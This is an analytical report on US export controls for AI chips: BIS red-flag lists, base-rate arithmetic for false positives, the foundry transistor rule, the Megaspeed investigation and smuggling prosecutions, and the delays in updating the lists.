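The flag for a purchaser in a country where exports require a license is easy to apply, but it restates a legal requirement that applies to honest and dishonest buyers alike. A buyer there whose purchase is already licensed may even be a safer customer than most, because officials have reviewed the sale.

Treating the license requirement as a warning sign can cause two mistakes. A reviewer who counts flags may count one against a customer who has done nothing unusual. More seriously, a salesperson may think a good explanation from the customer can resolve the flag, as it can for a virtual office, even though no explanation can replace a license.

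### The arithmetic of false positives

Suppose that a seller has 1,000 customers and 20 of them divert chips. A red flag marks 80% of the diverters and 15% of everyone else. (All these numbers are invented.)

- Diverters flagged: 80% of 20 = 16
- Lawful customers flagged: 15% of 980 = 147
- Total flagged: 163
- Share of flagged customers who are diverters: 16 ÷ 163 = 9.8%

The flag is useful because a flagged customer is about five times as likely to be a diverter as the average customer, and only four of the 837 unflagged customers are diverters. But about nine in ten flagged customers are lawful.

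Whether a 10% hit rate is acceptable depends on what the seller does next. If it spends an hour questioning each flagged customer, that takes about ten hours for each diverter on the list, which costs little compared with the price of an AI server. If it refuses all 163, it turns away nine lawful customers for every diverter. The flag can therefore justify asking questions without justifying a refusal. A 10% chance is also well short of the "high probability" in the EAR's definition of knowledge.

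#### What a second flag adds

Each flag multiplies the odds that a customer is a diverter. Before the flag, the odds are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Diverters trigger the flag 5.3 times as often as other customers (80% ÷ 15%), so the odds for a flagged customer are 5.3 to 49, or about 1 to 9.

A second flag with the same rates would multiply the odds by 5.3 again only if lawful customers who raised the first flag were no more likely than other lawful customers to raise the second, and the same were true of diverters.

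Flags often have a common cause, however. A new company has no purchase history, may have little online presence, and often uses a virtual office to save money. Suppose that among customers who raise the first flag, 60% of the lawful ones and 90% of the diverters also raise the second. The second flag then multiplies the odds of diversion by only 1.5 (90% ÷ 60%).

| Flags raised | Diverters | Lawful customers | Share who are diverters |
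|---|---|---|---|
| Any or none (all customers) | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One flag | 16 | 147 | 10% |
| Two flags with a common cause | 14 | 88 | 14% |
| Two unrelated flags | 13 | 22 | 37% |
| Three unrelated flags | 10 | 3 | 76% |

Two unrelated flags are therefore much stronger evidence than two that come from the same fact. In the Philippine example, the buyer's lack of purchase history and its virtual office were both natural for a company only ten months old. The unknown owner in the British Virgin Islands had nothing to do with the company's age, so that flag added more reason for suspicion. A reviewer who only counted the six flags would miss this difference.

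A seller that waited for all three flags before investigating a customer would miss ten of the 20 diverters in the table, because those ten never raise all three.

#### How common diversion is

The result also depends heavily on how many customers are diverters. If two of the 1,000 were, about 1% of flagged customers would be diverters. If 200 were, the share would be 57%. A flag that mostly produces false positives in Germany could be strong evidence of diversion in a market where smugglers place many of the orders.

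Nobody knows the rate for AI chips, but BIS's inspections of foreign buyers give a rough comparison. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 676 checks related mainly to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 of them favorable and 38 unfavorable. It rated the other 94 unverified, meaning the officer could not complete the check, for example because the officer could not find the company or the company would not cooperate.

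So about 6% of the checks found signs of a violation, or 20% if every unverified check had involved one. BIS had picked these buyers because it thought they were high-risk, yet most appeared to be following the rules, much as in the invented example. This is weak evidence about any particular red flag, because the specialists used different methods to choose the buyers. The ratings may also contain errors, since 111 of a sample of 157 checks lacked shipping records or other evidence in BIS's case system.

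### Naming goods by customs code

The Common High Priority List for Russia identifies goods by customs code, so applying it requires few of these judgments about customers. It grew from 38 items in July 2023 to 50 by February 2024.

The list does well on the first two tests, because a clerk can read the code on a form and a second clerk will usually read it the same way. Investigators can also use the codes to search trade statistics. If a small country's imports of a listed component suddenly triple, someone there may be sending the goods on to Russia.

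A seller can use a code to identify which orders deserve a closer look. This helps a distributor with 100,000 different products, most of which Russia's weapons makers do not need. The seller still has to examine the buyer, because diverters and lawful customers order the same goods.

An AI server maker has much less use for such a list, because it already knows which of its products are controlled. Its difficulty is finding out who the customer is, which a list of goods cannot solve.

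### The foundry due diligence rule

BIS's January 2025 rule for foundries, which make chips for other companies to sell, is more ambitious. A foundry works from a customer's design and may not know how powerful the finished chip will be. Before the rule, foundries relied on the October 2023 red flag for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that most AI chips use.

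BIS later found several problems with that flag. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to need a license, but the flag didn't cover them. A customer could order a chip just below the limit and have a packaging company build it into something more powerful. A foundry's contract might also forbid it to analyze the design file, which doesn't always reveal a chip's performance anyway.

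BIS therefore relied on facts that manufacturers could verify. A foundry always knows which manufacturing process it uses, and it can work with the packaging company to estimate the number of transistors in the finished product.

#### How the presumption works

The rule covers logic chips, which do calculations, made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one. Foundries have used such processes since about 2014, so the rule also reaches many chips for phones and other ordinary products. The foundry or packaging company must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centers, and so needs a license, unless one of three things is true:

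- The designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. Authorized designers are companies from Taiwan and certain US partner countries that agree to supply information about themselves, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the countries of concern, and attests that the transistor count is below the limit.
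- An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation. The first list had 24 such companies.

The basic limit is 30 billion transistors in the finished package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation of the rule does not mention 2028. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to continue, but on a literal reading the limit would fall back to 30 billion that year.

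The manufacturer can estimate the transistor count from the chip's area and transistor density, as it could for the older red flag. A hypothetical 280-square-millimeter chip with 100 million transistors per square millimeter has 28 billion transistors and passes. If the packaging company joins two of these chips, the package has 56 billion and fails. The older red flag would not have caught either chip before they were joined.

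The foundry rule does much better on the four tests than the red flag it was meant to improve on. Manufacturers can measure what it depends on, two engineers should get nearly the same number, and they can tell from the result whether they need a license. Officials rather than salespeople decide whether a new designer deserves approval, which takes time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (April 2026) gave designers until December 31 to apply, eight months longer than planned, partly because the bureau needed more time to process applications.

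#### Doubts that exact numbers leave

Manufacturers still had many questions about the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), for example, asked in its comments whether "dummy" transistors count. These transistors do no calculations, and factories add them to make production more even. A chip with 29 billion working transistors and two billion dummies could pass or fail depending on the answer.

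The association also pointed out that a foundry needed an approved packaging company's attestation about the final package before it could ship the chips to that company. The packaging company had not yet received the chips, so it could attest only to the plan for the package.

The association also complained that the rule covered harmless chips. It wanted exemptions for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, for test chips that foundries make to check their own processes, and for "multi-project wafers", on which several customers share the cost of a few hundred prototypes. Its members would save money from every exemption, but a rule that makes a foundry do paperwork for prototypes does produce false positives.

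For more than a year, it was also unclear whether the foundry rule fully applied, because it relied on a worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing in May 2025. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) said the foundry rule remained in effect. But John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS for a clarification, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026). He warned that foundries might think they could send unpackaged chips to unapproved designers outside China without the checks, though many companies already assumed they could not.

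#### The November 2026 narrowing

The November 2026 rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption for foundries. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule left fewer ways to overcome that presumption for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized.

The South Korean newspaper ETNews reported that BIS had sharply cut back chipmakers' option of using an approved packaging company to quickly process orders from designers in third countries. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in those countries. The newspaper expected the change to hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies.

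The change shows that counting transistors was not enough, because an honest packaging company can count them accurately without knowing who is behind the designer. BIS had reduced the question about the chip to a simple calculation, but officials still had to look at the customer.

### What companies say about clarity

Rules with precise technical limits can still be unclear. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, from December 2024, covers the chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023, which contain many such limits. GAO analyzed 145 public comments, as summarized by BIS, and interviewed four chip companies, two industry associations and an outside lawyer. One complaint was that two engineers could read the same part of a rule in completely different ways. Another was that companies could not tell whether a household appliance counted as a "computer".

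Confusion also affected lawful trade. Some companies stopped exporting until they understood the rules, and some dropped customers they thought might worry BIS. Companies with thousands of suppliers found that each supplier had its own interpretation of the rules. BIS responded by answering common questions on its website and simplifying how companies calculate a chip's performance. Some interviewees said the agency had improved over time.

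The GAO report is good evidence that companies struggled, but it can't show how many did, because companies with complaints are more likely to comment. It also predates the May 2025 red flags. The best evidence on those comes from a BIS advisory committee meeting the following month, where Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association said that several of the flags had "created new compliance questions", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* (2025). The association asked BIS to publish answers to common questions, and a BIS official said that some were on the way. The article does not specify which flags Woolf meant.

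Woolf gave a clearer example from the notice on Huawei's chips. BIS had warned companies against taking any action "with respect to" the chips, and association members could not tell what that phrase covered. A company that ships ordinary parts may not know whether its customer uses a Huawei chip somewhere in the same data center.

Felice Laird, a consultant and former Commerce Department official, told the same meeting that it was "unrealistic" to expect every company to comply thoroughly with hundreds of pages of chip controls. Large companies can hire lawyers to interpret the rules, but smaller ones struggle. More precise red flags would help small sellers only if BIS kept them short.

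### The case for vague red flags

There is a good argument for leaving some red flags vague, because an evader can stay just within an exact limit. After BIS set performance limits for chips in October 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese customers slightly weaker ones. BIS concluded that these offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models (CSIS 2025) and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia was obeying the law, but a smuggler can use a published limit in the same way. If sellers investigated only companies founded after October 2022, a smuggler could buy a dormant company founded in 2018.

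Vague terms also cover schemes nobody has thought of yet. None of the eleven flags mentions a customer who wants the serial numbers removed from its servers, but BIS's general guidance tells firms to look for anything abnormal, so a seller could hardly claim that the request was normal.

A fixed limit can help a smuggler, who can split a large order to stay below it. Suppose a smuggler wants 2,000 GPUs and every seller investigates orders of 500 or more. The smuggler can avoid investigation by ordering 400 from each of five sellers. Now suppose the chance of an investigation rises with the size of the order instead, from 2% for 20 GPUs to 20% for 200. If the smuggler places ten orders of 200 with different sellers, the chance that at least one investigates is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With 100 orders of 20, it is 87%.

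But lawful customers also can't tell what will make a seller suspicious or how to avoid it, and two similar companies may get different treatment. Vague flags also leave sellers exposed, since BIS can decide afterwards that an increase in orders was "significant". And smugglers can learn a seller's limits by placing small orders and seeing which ones prompt questions.

Random checks can create some of the same uncertainty for smugglers without vague wording. A seller could visit a randomly chosen one in five of its customers' data centers, in addition to those with red flags. A smuggler could not avoid the visits by keeping its orders small, and an honest customer would have no reason to see a visit as an accusation.

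A seller can also write its own exact definitions of BIS's vague terms and keep them confidential. Each firm would need to adjust the numbers in the examples below to its own customers.

| BIS's wording | A possible definition for the firm's reviewers |
|---|---|
| A "significant increase" in exports | The order has more than twice the computing power that the customer bought in the previous two years |
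| "Little to no presence online" | Nothing about the company outside its own website is more than six months old |
| An address "similar to" a listed party's | The two are in the same building and share a floor, a phone number or a director |
| Not a "unique storefront" | The end user has no lease or payroll records for any site |

Reviewers who use these definitions should agree more often, and a customer who reads BIS's list still won't know the seller's limits. Reviewers would also need permission to flag anything else that looks odd, because BIS says its lists are not exhaustive. BIS does not have to accept a firm's definitions, and it would have good reason to suspect a firm that set each limit just high enough to clear its largest customer.

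## Comparing the lists with known and suspected diversion cases

A seller can test its red-flag definitions against customers that later came under suspicion. The largest of these is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud provider that obtained billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and is now under criminal investigation in the United States. Nobody has proved that it broke the law. US prosecutors have also described several smuggling schemes in enough detail to consider who could have noticed them.

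### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. 7Road split it off in 2023, according to a New York Times investigation that World Trade Scanner republished as *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025).

Bloomberg traced Megaspeed's ownership in December 2025, and Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarizes its findings. 7Road sold the business to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le (also known as Alice Huang). In November 2023, that company sold it to a shell company owned by a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

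If Megaspeed had still been a Chinese subsidiary, its purchases would have needed a license. Nvidia's compliance team looked into the company and decided it was Singaporean.

Large shipments to Megaspeed began in mid-2024. The Times reported that the company bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in three months and roughly another $1 billion over the next nine. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to count at least $4.6 billion in shipments and about 136,000 chips by November 2025.

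Some later figures are higher. The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang...* puts the shipments at $7.5 billion or more, and Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental...* gives a figure of 240,000 chips. According to both headlines, the chips went to China, but neither the US nor the Singaporean government has confirmed this.

### From investigation to Entity List

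The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on November 16 that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. Singapore's police and customs service started theirs in February 2025 over suspected false declarations in server purchases, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

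In May 2025, the month BIS published its red-flag list for AI chips, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's site and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

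The new list may not have influenced Nvidia's decision. Like a red-flag letter, a request for records about one named customer is a far stronger warning than a published list.

In October 2025, four months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, an Nvidia spokesman told the Times that staff had visited that week and found no evidence of diversion. He described Megaspeed as a small commercial cloud like many others. His statement can be consistent with the decision to stop sales, since a seller may stop as a precaution while believing the customer is innocent. But another supplier that relied on his statement would have had no reason to stop its own sales.

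A data center landlord also acted before the US government did. In February 2026, Bain Capital's data center business told lenders that another company had taken over all 68.4 megawatts of capacity reserved for Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, effective the same day. According to the paper, officials will review license applications for these companies with a presumption of denial.

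Other departments had wanted the listing sooner. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*, quotes Senator Pete Ricketts as saying that State, Treasury and the War Department had supported it. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that President Trump explained the delay by saying the Commerce Secretary had been careful not to upset China. If that is right, Megaspeed's earlier absence from the list was not a reliable sign to sellers that officials thought it was safe.

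#### The congressional questioning

House lawmakers questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. The House interview of Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was scheduled for December 2, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). At the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing on December 3, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

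Jensen Huang told senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He thought the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). When asked about people who rent computing power from cloud companies, he said, "they're not my customers".

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China or would do so. He added that he had not suspected Megaspeed of this. Those statements are about belief, while the legal test is whether Nvidia was aware of a high probability of diversion. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

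### What nobody has established

The Entity List rule cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are involved in diversion or will become involved. Bot Mutiny points out that the rule does not state that any diversion occurred. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, but it found discrepancies between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the data centers available to house them. Nvidia said its inspections had accounted for all the chips.

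Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has cooperated with US authorities and hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. The inventory could be strong evidence if the lawyers publish it with serial numbers and locations, but rather weak evidence if they only announce the total.

In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed any offense. They also found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, and barred her from returning to the country.

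Even a complete inventory of the chips would not show who owned Megaspeed. If a Chinese company secretly controlled it, the sales needed a license even if every chip was still in Malaysia. Megaspeed's clients included Alibaba, but a provider could generally rent chips to such a Chinese customer lawfully before the remote-access rule of November 2026.

### The signs a seller could have seen

Nvidia officials told the Times that Megaspeed had raised no red flags, but Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official under President Biden, told the newspaper that the company had raised many. The public record supports Bartnick's claim that there were many red flags, although most of them have an innocent explanation.

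| Sign | Matching flag or check in BIS guidance | How a seller could have found it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchases before October 2022; split off in 2023 | Purchase history; date of incorporation | Company register | Many AI cloud companies are new |
| Chinese parent until 2023, then two changes of owner within the year | Ownership check | Company registers, as far as they go | Nvidia found no Chinese shareholders |
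| A director based in Shanghai | Location of the headquarters | Business records and social media | Directors can live abroad |
| $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, against $4.6 billion in later imports | Whether the order fits the business | Financial accounts | Lenders or customers may have paid |
| A near-empty office in Singapore | End user without premises of its own | A visit | The servers and staff may be elsewhere |
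| More chips than the known data centers seemed to hold | Data center without enough power, cooling or space | Adding up all the orders | Some sites may not be public |
| Chinese cloud customers | Cloud users headquartered in China | Asking for customer contracts | Such rentals were generally lawful |

Most of these signs existed in 2024, when the first billion dollars' worth of chips shipped, but BIS did not publish its red flags for AI chips until May 2025. Sellers in 2024 did have the general list in Supplement No. 3, where a customer with little or no business background was already a red flag.

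The cash figure is probably the most useful entry in the table. The company being new explains its lack of purchase history and perhaps its empty office, but it doesn't explain how a firm with $5.7 million could pay for imports worth about 800 times as much. The Times could not find out where the money came from. None of the eleven flags in the 2025 list covers financing, so a reviewer who checked only those flags would have missed this mismatch.

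A seller could also have worked out how much electricity the chips needed. In eight-chip servers, 136,000 chips would need roughly 170 megawatts before cooling if they were all H100s and 250 if they were all B300s. The 68.4 megawatts that Bain's company had set aside would have run between a quarter and two-fifths of the chips. Megaspeed used other sites in Malaysia and Indonesia, so the shortfall does not prove that any chips were missing, but a seller could have asked where the other 100 megawatts or more were.

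Most server makers could not have done that calculation, because each knows only its own deliveries. Nvidia was in a better position because all the chips were its own, but other companies made most of the sales to Megaspeed. According to the trade records the Times used, most of the chips came from Aivres, a California company. The data firm WireScreen identifies Aivres as a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could buy Nvidia's chips freely because it was a US company.

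The 2025 flags help a seller judge a buyer, but they don't cover how a chip maker should judge the distributor or server maker in between. That intermediary may have more contact with the buyer and less reason to ask difficult questions.

### What only governments knew

Commerce had been suspicious of Megaspeed since 2024, but the joint statement mentions no warning to Nvidia before the May 2025 request for records. Megaspeed was buying heavily for much of that time. A red-flag letter in 2024 would have obliged Nvidia to look more closely, but it might also have alerted Megaspeed. The two departments have not explained how they weighed the risks.

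Singapore's investigators had customs declarations they suspected were false, and US intelligence agencies reportedly had information about Alice Huang's contacts in China. No seller could have found either. Jensen Huang testified that the government had never briefed him about her.

Reporters obtained much of the rest from trade-data services, company registers and visits to the listed addresses. The Times visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people. No seller could do that for an ordinary order, but the expense would be small when a customer is spending a billion dollars in three months.

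### Four smuggling prosecutions

By November 2026, the Justice Department had charged 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Its announcements and court filings in four of the cases describe schemes that differ a good deal in size and method. One defendant in the Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 along with his company, Hao Global. The other descriptions below are prosecutors' allegations.

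In California, prosecutors charged two people connected with ALX Solutions, a company founded soon after the 2022 controls began. According to prosecutors, the company sent chips to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China. In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with sending or trying to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, using a Tampa company called Janford Realtor that had never sold any real estate.

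The Texas case concerned at least $160 million in chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025. In New York, prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors said the company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Supermicro was not a defendant.

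| Case and date of charges or announcement | Warning signs in the allegations | Who noticed first | What exposed the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California, August 2025 | New company; freight companies as recipients; payments from unrelated firms | Not disclosed | Payment and shipping records; a US officer could not confirm that a Singapore buyer existed at its stated address |
| Janford Realtor, Florida, November 2025 | Buyer's business did not fit the goods; $3.9 million from China; false paperwork | Not disclosed | Agents stopped two later shipments |
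| Hao Global and others, Texas, December 2025 | Buyers acting for someone else; false destinations; more than $50 million from China | Not disclosed | A federal investigation that seized chips and cash |
| Servers for a Southeast Asian company, New York, March 2026 | Very large orders; servers missing from the declared site | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; prosecutors say decoy equipment had deceived inspectors |

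The announcements do not credit a seller's red-flag check with starting any of the four investigations. Prosecutors often keep the origin of a case secret, particularly if it was an informant or a bank's suspicious activity report, so an undisclosed tip from a seller may have helped.

BIS's lists cover several of these signs. A freight company as the final recipient is on both the general list and the AI chip list, and the general list warns about goods that do not fit the buyer's business, such as AI servers ordered by a realtor. But the sellers in these cases were not always well placed to act on the signs. In Florida, the owner of the electronics company that supplied Janford Realtor was himself a defendant. In Texas, some sellers were told that the chips were for customers in the United States. A sale within the country normally needs no export license, so sellers may never ask about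 a foreign headquarters or data center.

Payments from China appear in three of the four cases. The 2025 list for chip sellers has no payment flag, while the November 2023 notice to banks has several. A chip maker two sales away from the smuggler would not have seen these payments, but the smuggler's bank would have. The cases therefore strengthen the argument for a FinCEN alert on AI chips.

The New York allegations are more worrying for sellers that do what BIS recommends, because prosecutors say the defendants prepared for site visits. An inspector should therefore see the servers running and check their identities electronically instead of counting boxes and reading labels. Nvidia says its new Fleet Intelligence software can help verify where chips are, though Jensen Huang told senators some customers and countries might not accept it.

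### How many chips smugglers have moved

The charges give a minimum for a few schemes but not the total amount of smuggling. In June 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They inferred these figures from public reports of smuggling and other evidence about the market. The range is wide because so little of the trade is observable.

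The Financial Times drew on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the trade to conclude in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At about $500,000 for an eight-chip server, that is around 16,000 chips. This is firmer evidence than a modelled estimate, but it leaves out any deals the reporters did not find.

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) wrote that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That estimate does not show how many chips were smuggled, because it also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, often lawfully.

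The Megaspeed case makes all such estimates less certain. The company imported 136,000 chips, nearly as many as the median estimate for all of 2024, though over a longer period. Analysts who assume the chips stayed in Southeast Asia will get a very different total from those who assume a large share went to China.

### Why the cases cannot measure accuracy

Red flags are easy to find in Megaspeed's file now that a newspaper investigation has shown which details mattered. A compliance officer in early 2024 didn't have that information and saw a new company in an industry full of new companies. The same officer may have cleared ten other companies that had equally thin records and turned out to be honest.

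The prosecutions are a biased sample because they include only schemes that investigators found. Smugglers with better cover stories may raise none of the published flags. The charges also don't list every sign in each case, since prosecutors choose facts that help to prove a crime and have no reason to mention that a buyer had a convincing website or a real office.

The most serious gap in the data is the number of lawful customers with the same flags, which is needed to calculate false positives. Nvidia's spokesman said that Megaspeed resembled many other companies worldwide. Even if he was wrong about Megaspeed, sellers still have to distinguish diverters from lawful customers that resemble them.

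BIS could fill part of that gap with records it already has. It could take the information sellers had about Megaspeed in early 2024, mix it with the files of 50 other new cloud companies from the same year, and remove the names. Reviewers who did not know the outcomes would then apply the published flags. If they flagged Megaspeed and 45 of the others, the flags would have covered the suspect but given sellers little help in choosing which customers to investigate.

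## How quickly the lists are updated

Companies that sold to Megaspeed in 2024 had only the general red flags in Supplement No. 3, which BIS had written mostly for other goods.

### Changes since October 2022

When the chip controls began in October 2022, the general list had 14 red flags, and BIS had not amended it since May 2014. BIS then amended it four times in less than two years. By the end of September 2025 it had 29 flags.

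| Date | Document | What changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | First AI chip controls | No new red flags | BIS has revised the controls many times |
| October 25, 2023 | Second round of chip rules | Flags 15–19, on chip factories and supercomputers | Still on the list in January 2026 |
| November 6, 2023 | FinCEN and BIS notice to banks | 13 flags, mostly on payments and trade documents | Search term still available |
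| December 2, 2024 | Third round of chip rules | Flags 20–27, on uncertain end users, servicing, successors to listed companies and connected factories | Still on the list in January 2026 |
| January 15, 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Flag 28, on cloud providers that help train advanced models | BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 and rescinded it in November 2026 |
| January 16, 2025 | Foundry rule | Transistor limits and approved companies, for cases that flag 19 handled badly | Narrowed in November 2026 |
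| May 13, 2025 | Diversion guidance | Eleven flags for AI chip sales, published outside the EAR | Not part of the numbered list |
| September 30, 2025 | Affiliates rule | Flag 29, on listed owners | Suspended since November 10, 2025 |
| January 15, 2026 | License policy for some chips bound for China | Recipients must screen customers to prevent unauthorized remote access | Applies to those licenses |
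| February 3, 2026 | Change to Country Group D:5 | Cambodian companies drop out of the headquarters checks | In force |
| May 31, 2026 | Headquarters guidance | No new flag; confirms an existing license requirement | Requirement still applies |
| November 9, 2026 | Extension of the affiliates suspension | Flag 29 remains suspended | Runs to January 10, 2027 |
| November 19, 2026 | Remote-access rule | License requirement for large cloud services to companies from countries of concern | Comments open until January 19, 2027 |

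In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS responded to comments on the previous year's chip rules. According to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, the new flags were mainly meant to help foundries recognize restricted chip designs from countries of concern. Under one flag, sellers are to look at what a customer's website advertised before October 7, 2022, because a company that once offered to make advanced chips may have removed the claim when it became a disadvantage. BIS also used October 2022 as a dividing line in its May 2025 flags on purchase history.

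The red flags added in December 2024 were more relevant to AI servers. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight, one of which applies when a seller cannot tell who will ultimately own or use the goods. BIS's example was chip-making equipment ordered by a distributor that has no factory, but it also mentioned advanced computing items. Server sellers therefore had at least one relevant new flag five months before the diversion list.

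#### The cloud flag and the November 2026 rule

Flag 28 concerns a provider that helps a customer train an AI model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fall under classification 4E091. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* applied the flag to customers headquartered outside a short list of partner countries. BIS worried that the customer would export the finished model without a license. The provider was supposed to ask about this and either apply for a license or tell the customer to apply.

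The November 2026 rule removed classification 4E091, as Morrison Foerster explains, so flag 28, which depends on it, can no longer apply to any model's weights. BIS also listed Part 732, which contains the red flags, among the ten parts of the EAR that the rule amends. The most likely reason is that BIS deleted flag 28 along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, but this is an inference, since Part 732 contains other material and BIS doesn't mention red flags in its summary of the rule. A cloud provider should check the current text of Supplement No. 3 before it updates its procedures, in case BIS replaced the flag with a new one.

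Either way, the rule made a much bigger change for cloud providers than the loss of flag 28, because they now need a license to serve some customers who previously only gave them reason to ask questions.

### Three ways to measure the delay

How slow BIS looks depends on where the count starts and ends. The table rounds each delay to the nearest month.

| What the delay measures | Start | End | Months |
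|---|---|---|---|
| From the chip controls to the first flags for foundries | October 7, 2022 | October 25, 2023 | 13 |
| From the chip controls to a notice telling banks to watch for AI chips | October 7, 2022 | November 6, 2023 | 13 |
| From the chip controls to a general flag that mentions advanced computing items | October 7, 2022 | December 2, 2024 | 26 |
| From the chip controls to a list for AI chip sellers | October 7, 2022 | May 13, 2025 | 31 |
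| From press reports of chip imports through third-country companies to the list | June 2023 | May 13, 2025 | 23 |
| From press reports of Chinese companies renting restricted chips to the list | March 2023 | May 13, 2025 | 26 |
| From the foundry flag to the foundry rule | October 25, 2023 | January 16, 2025 | 15 |
| From the cloud-customer flag to the remote-access rule | May 13, 2025 | November 19, 2026 | 18 |

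#### From a control to a warning

The 31-month figure is fair for a company that sells AI servers, because the earlier flags were mostly about making chips. But BIS gave the chip industry its first specific advice sooner, after about 13 months.

The government moved much faster on Russia. The United States imposed broad export controls on February 24, 2022, the day of the invasion, and FinCEN and BIS issued their first joint alert four months later, on June 28. This comparison makes the Russia alert look somewhat better than it was, because many of its flags could have applied to any smuggler. But the alert shows that the agencies can publish quickly when a subject is urgent enough, even if the first version is rough.

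#### From a tactic to a flag

In March 2023, the Financial Times reported that Chinese AI companies were renting restricted Nvidia chips through cloud providers. That June, Reuters reported that dealers in Shenzhen were selling the chips, and that some dealers got them through companies registered in places such as Singapore and Taiwan. In May 2025, BIS listed warning signs of both practices.

The delays could be longer than those in the table, since someone may have reported either practice earlier and BIS may have known about it before any journalist did. Renting the chips was generally legal, so BIS had less reason to publish a warning about it than about smuggling, at least until it decided that such rentals were a problem.

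The lists already included some tactics, so there was no delay in adding them. A freight forwarder as the final destination was a red flag long before 2022, and prosecutors say that ALX Solutions, the California company charged in August 2025, sent chips to freight companies. Faster updates would not have helped a seller who overlooked that flag.

#### From a warning to a rule

The rule for foundries came 15 months after the red flag, and the rule for cloud providers came after 18 months. In the foundry rule, BIS sought to replace estimates that had proved unreliable with "objective, bright-line rules." Between the flag and the rule, firms in both industries had to decide for themselves how to handle customers who would later need the government's approval.

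The cloud figure would be 22 months if counted from flag 28 in January 2025, but that flag concerned exports of trained models, while the May flag and the November 2026 rule both concern who is using the chips. BIS began requiring a license for large rentals to Chinese companies 44 months after the March 2023 press report.

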